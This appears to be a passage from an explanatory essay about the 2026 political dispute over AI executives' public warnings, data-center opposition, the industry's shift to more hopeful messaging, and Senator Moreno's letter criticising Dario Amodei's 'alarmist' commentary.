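Andy Masley is worried about AI but does not welcome the backlash, although Baker's argument might suggest that people with such worries would. In an undated blog post, he explains why he keeps correcting false beliefs about data centers instead of going along with them for the sake of AI safety. He thinks that hostility to data centers is unlikely to make AI safer by itself, and that at best it offers a chance to get more people thinking seriously about the technology. He calls these opinions "not-super-confident". Like Baker, he doubts that blocking data centers is a good way to deal with AI's dangers.

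Some former insiders were angrier at the companies than at the warnings. Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote in August that nearly everyone at OpenAI or Anthropic had become a cog. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, accused the companies of "rationalizing why they need to win" while endangering everybody. Neither was replying to Baker. In their view, Amodei's fault is that he keeps building the technology he warns about, and speaking more hopefully would make that worse.

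The opponents of data centers, whom Baker accused Amodei of helping, seem to have said little about the quarrel. Their demands partly show how much they rely on fear of AI. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to immediately halt the construction and expansion of AI data centers. Mint Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) lists three conditions for lifting the moratorium: AI must be safe and effective, its gains must reach workers, and data centers must not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment.

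The first condition supports Baker's argument, at least as it applies to national politicians, because it makes the safety of AI models a reason to refuse a data center. But the legislation sets two other conditions, so a company that proved its models safe would still have to meet those on wages and bills. Representative Ro Khanna took a different approach on August 6 with a resolution for a "Data Center Bill of Rights", which would protect people's right to oppose a data center for any reason.

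Public opinion researchers also seem to have stayed out of the dispute. They were best placed to test whether Amodei's words had changed anyone's mind about data centers, and without them the two sides mostly argued from impressions.

### The industry changes its message

In the second half of August, the industry began doing something like what Baker had recommended. Axios described a much more disciplined campaign to persuade skeptics of data centers instead of browbeating them. Build American AI was also starting a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited money, to support candidates who share its aims. Baker began his own case for data centers with water, arguing that newer ones can use far less fresh water than older ones.

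Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, wrote publicly that "we gotta figure out a new narrative on this data center thing". Wilkins (2026), in *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers*, used the remark to argue that executives were cynically changing their message in full view of the public they hoped to persuade.

Wilkins distrusts the old warnings as much as the new, hopeful message. He thinks executives talked about an AI apocalypse to impress investors and to frighten everyone else into giving them power over regulation. If so, Baker and Amodei were arguing about which sales pitch works better. That view doesn't fit Amodei well, because he warned about AI for years before he had a company to promote, and his proposals would put the heaviest duties on Anthropic. But Wilkins's reaction shows how suspicious readers will probably take the hopeful message, as Amodei had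 predicted.

Wilkins's main example was Zuckerberg's essay, in which he promised that AI would "free up time for the things you enjoy". Wilkins replied that Meta's treatment of its own workers suggested otherwise. Transformer mentions a Reuters report that Meta had planned to cut some teams by up to 60%, and that Zuckerberg called off a second round of layoffs only hours before the first took effect in May. The *All-In* hosts had just recommended Zuckerberg as a model spokesman, but people who know about the layoffs may find his optimism less persuasive than the hosts did.

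John Carmack, a video game pioneer who now runs an AI startup, considered paying for a billboard after seeing signs against data centers in his neighbourhood. It would have said that data centers are "awesome" and that Texas should lead. Wingfield reports in *The AI and Data Center Image Problem* that Carmack compared hostility to AI with the backlash against nuclear power, which grew rapidly after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. If that comparison is right, AI companies should worry more about preventing accidents than about how their chief executives talk about AI.

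Baker's criticism does not explain the new message. Zuckerberg published his essay on August 10, before Baker said anything about Amodei, and Wilkins attributes the change to political and financial pressure. Republicans, who feared losing a Senate seat in Ohio, had reportedly sent AI companies a memo asking them to stop enraging voters. The companies also had so much construction at stake that they probably did not need Baker's post to recognize the problem.

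AI companies began speaking more hopefully about their buildings, as Baker had asked, but they also sounded more worried about their models, which was closer to what Amodei had been doing all along. In the same week that Axios and Wilkins described the new campaign, Transformer reported that OpenAI had called the Hugging Face hack "a 'warning shot'" for the world and asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law OpenAI had once opposed. OpenAI also published an open letter, signed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations, warning that attacks using AI would become "far more widespread and sophisticated".

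### Senator Moreno's letter

On October 5, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei accusing him of an "alarmist approach" and "panic-inducing commentary". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Moreno could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Investors were then discussing valuing the company at nearly $2 trillion, which Moreno put at about 42 times its revenue.

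Moreno's letter sounds like Baker's post, but he drew most of his evidence from later events. He cited Coxon's resignation in protest in September, Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction, and Amodei's comment to CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". Only Amodei's 25% estimate predated the post. Moreno therefore had enough reason to write without Baker, and two of the four statements he objected to came from people other than Amodei.

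Baker had suggested that Amodei talk about advances in medicine, while Moreno wanted him to emphasise national security and explain how AI can defend Americans against the threats he describes. Amodei's long essays propose defences, but the short quotations in Moreno's letter don't include them.

Moreno's question about investors is easier to answer than he implies. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers about serious risks. If Amodei believes that AI has a substantial chance of ending in disaster, hiding that belief before the sale would have wronged the investors Moreno wanted to protect.
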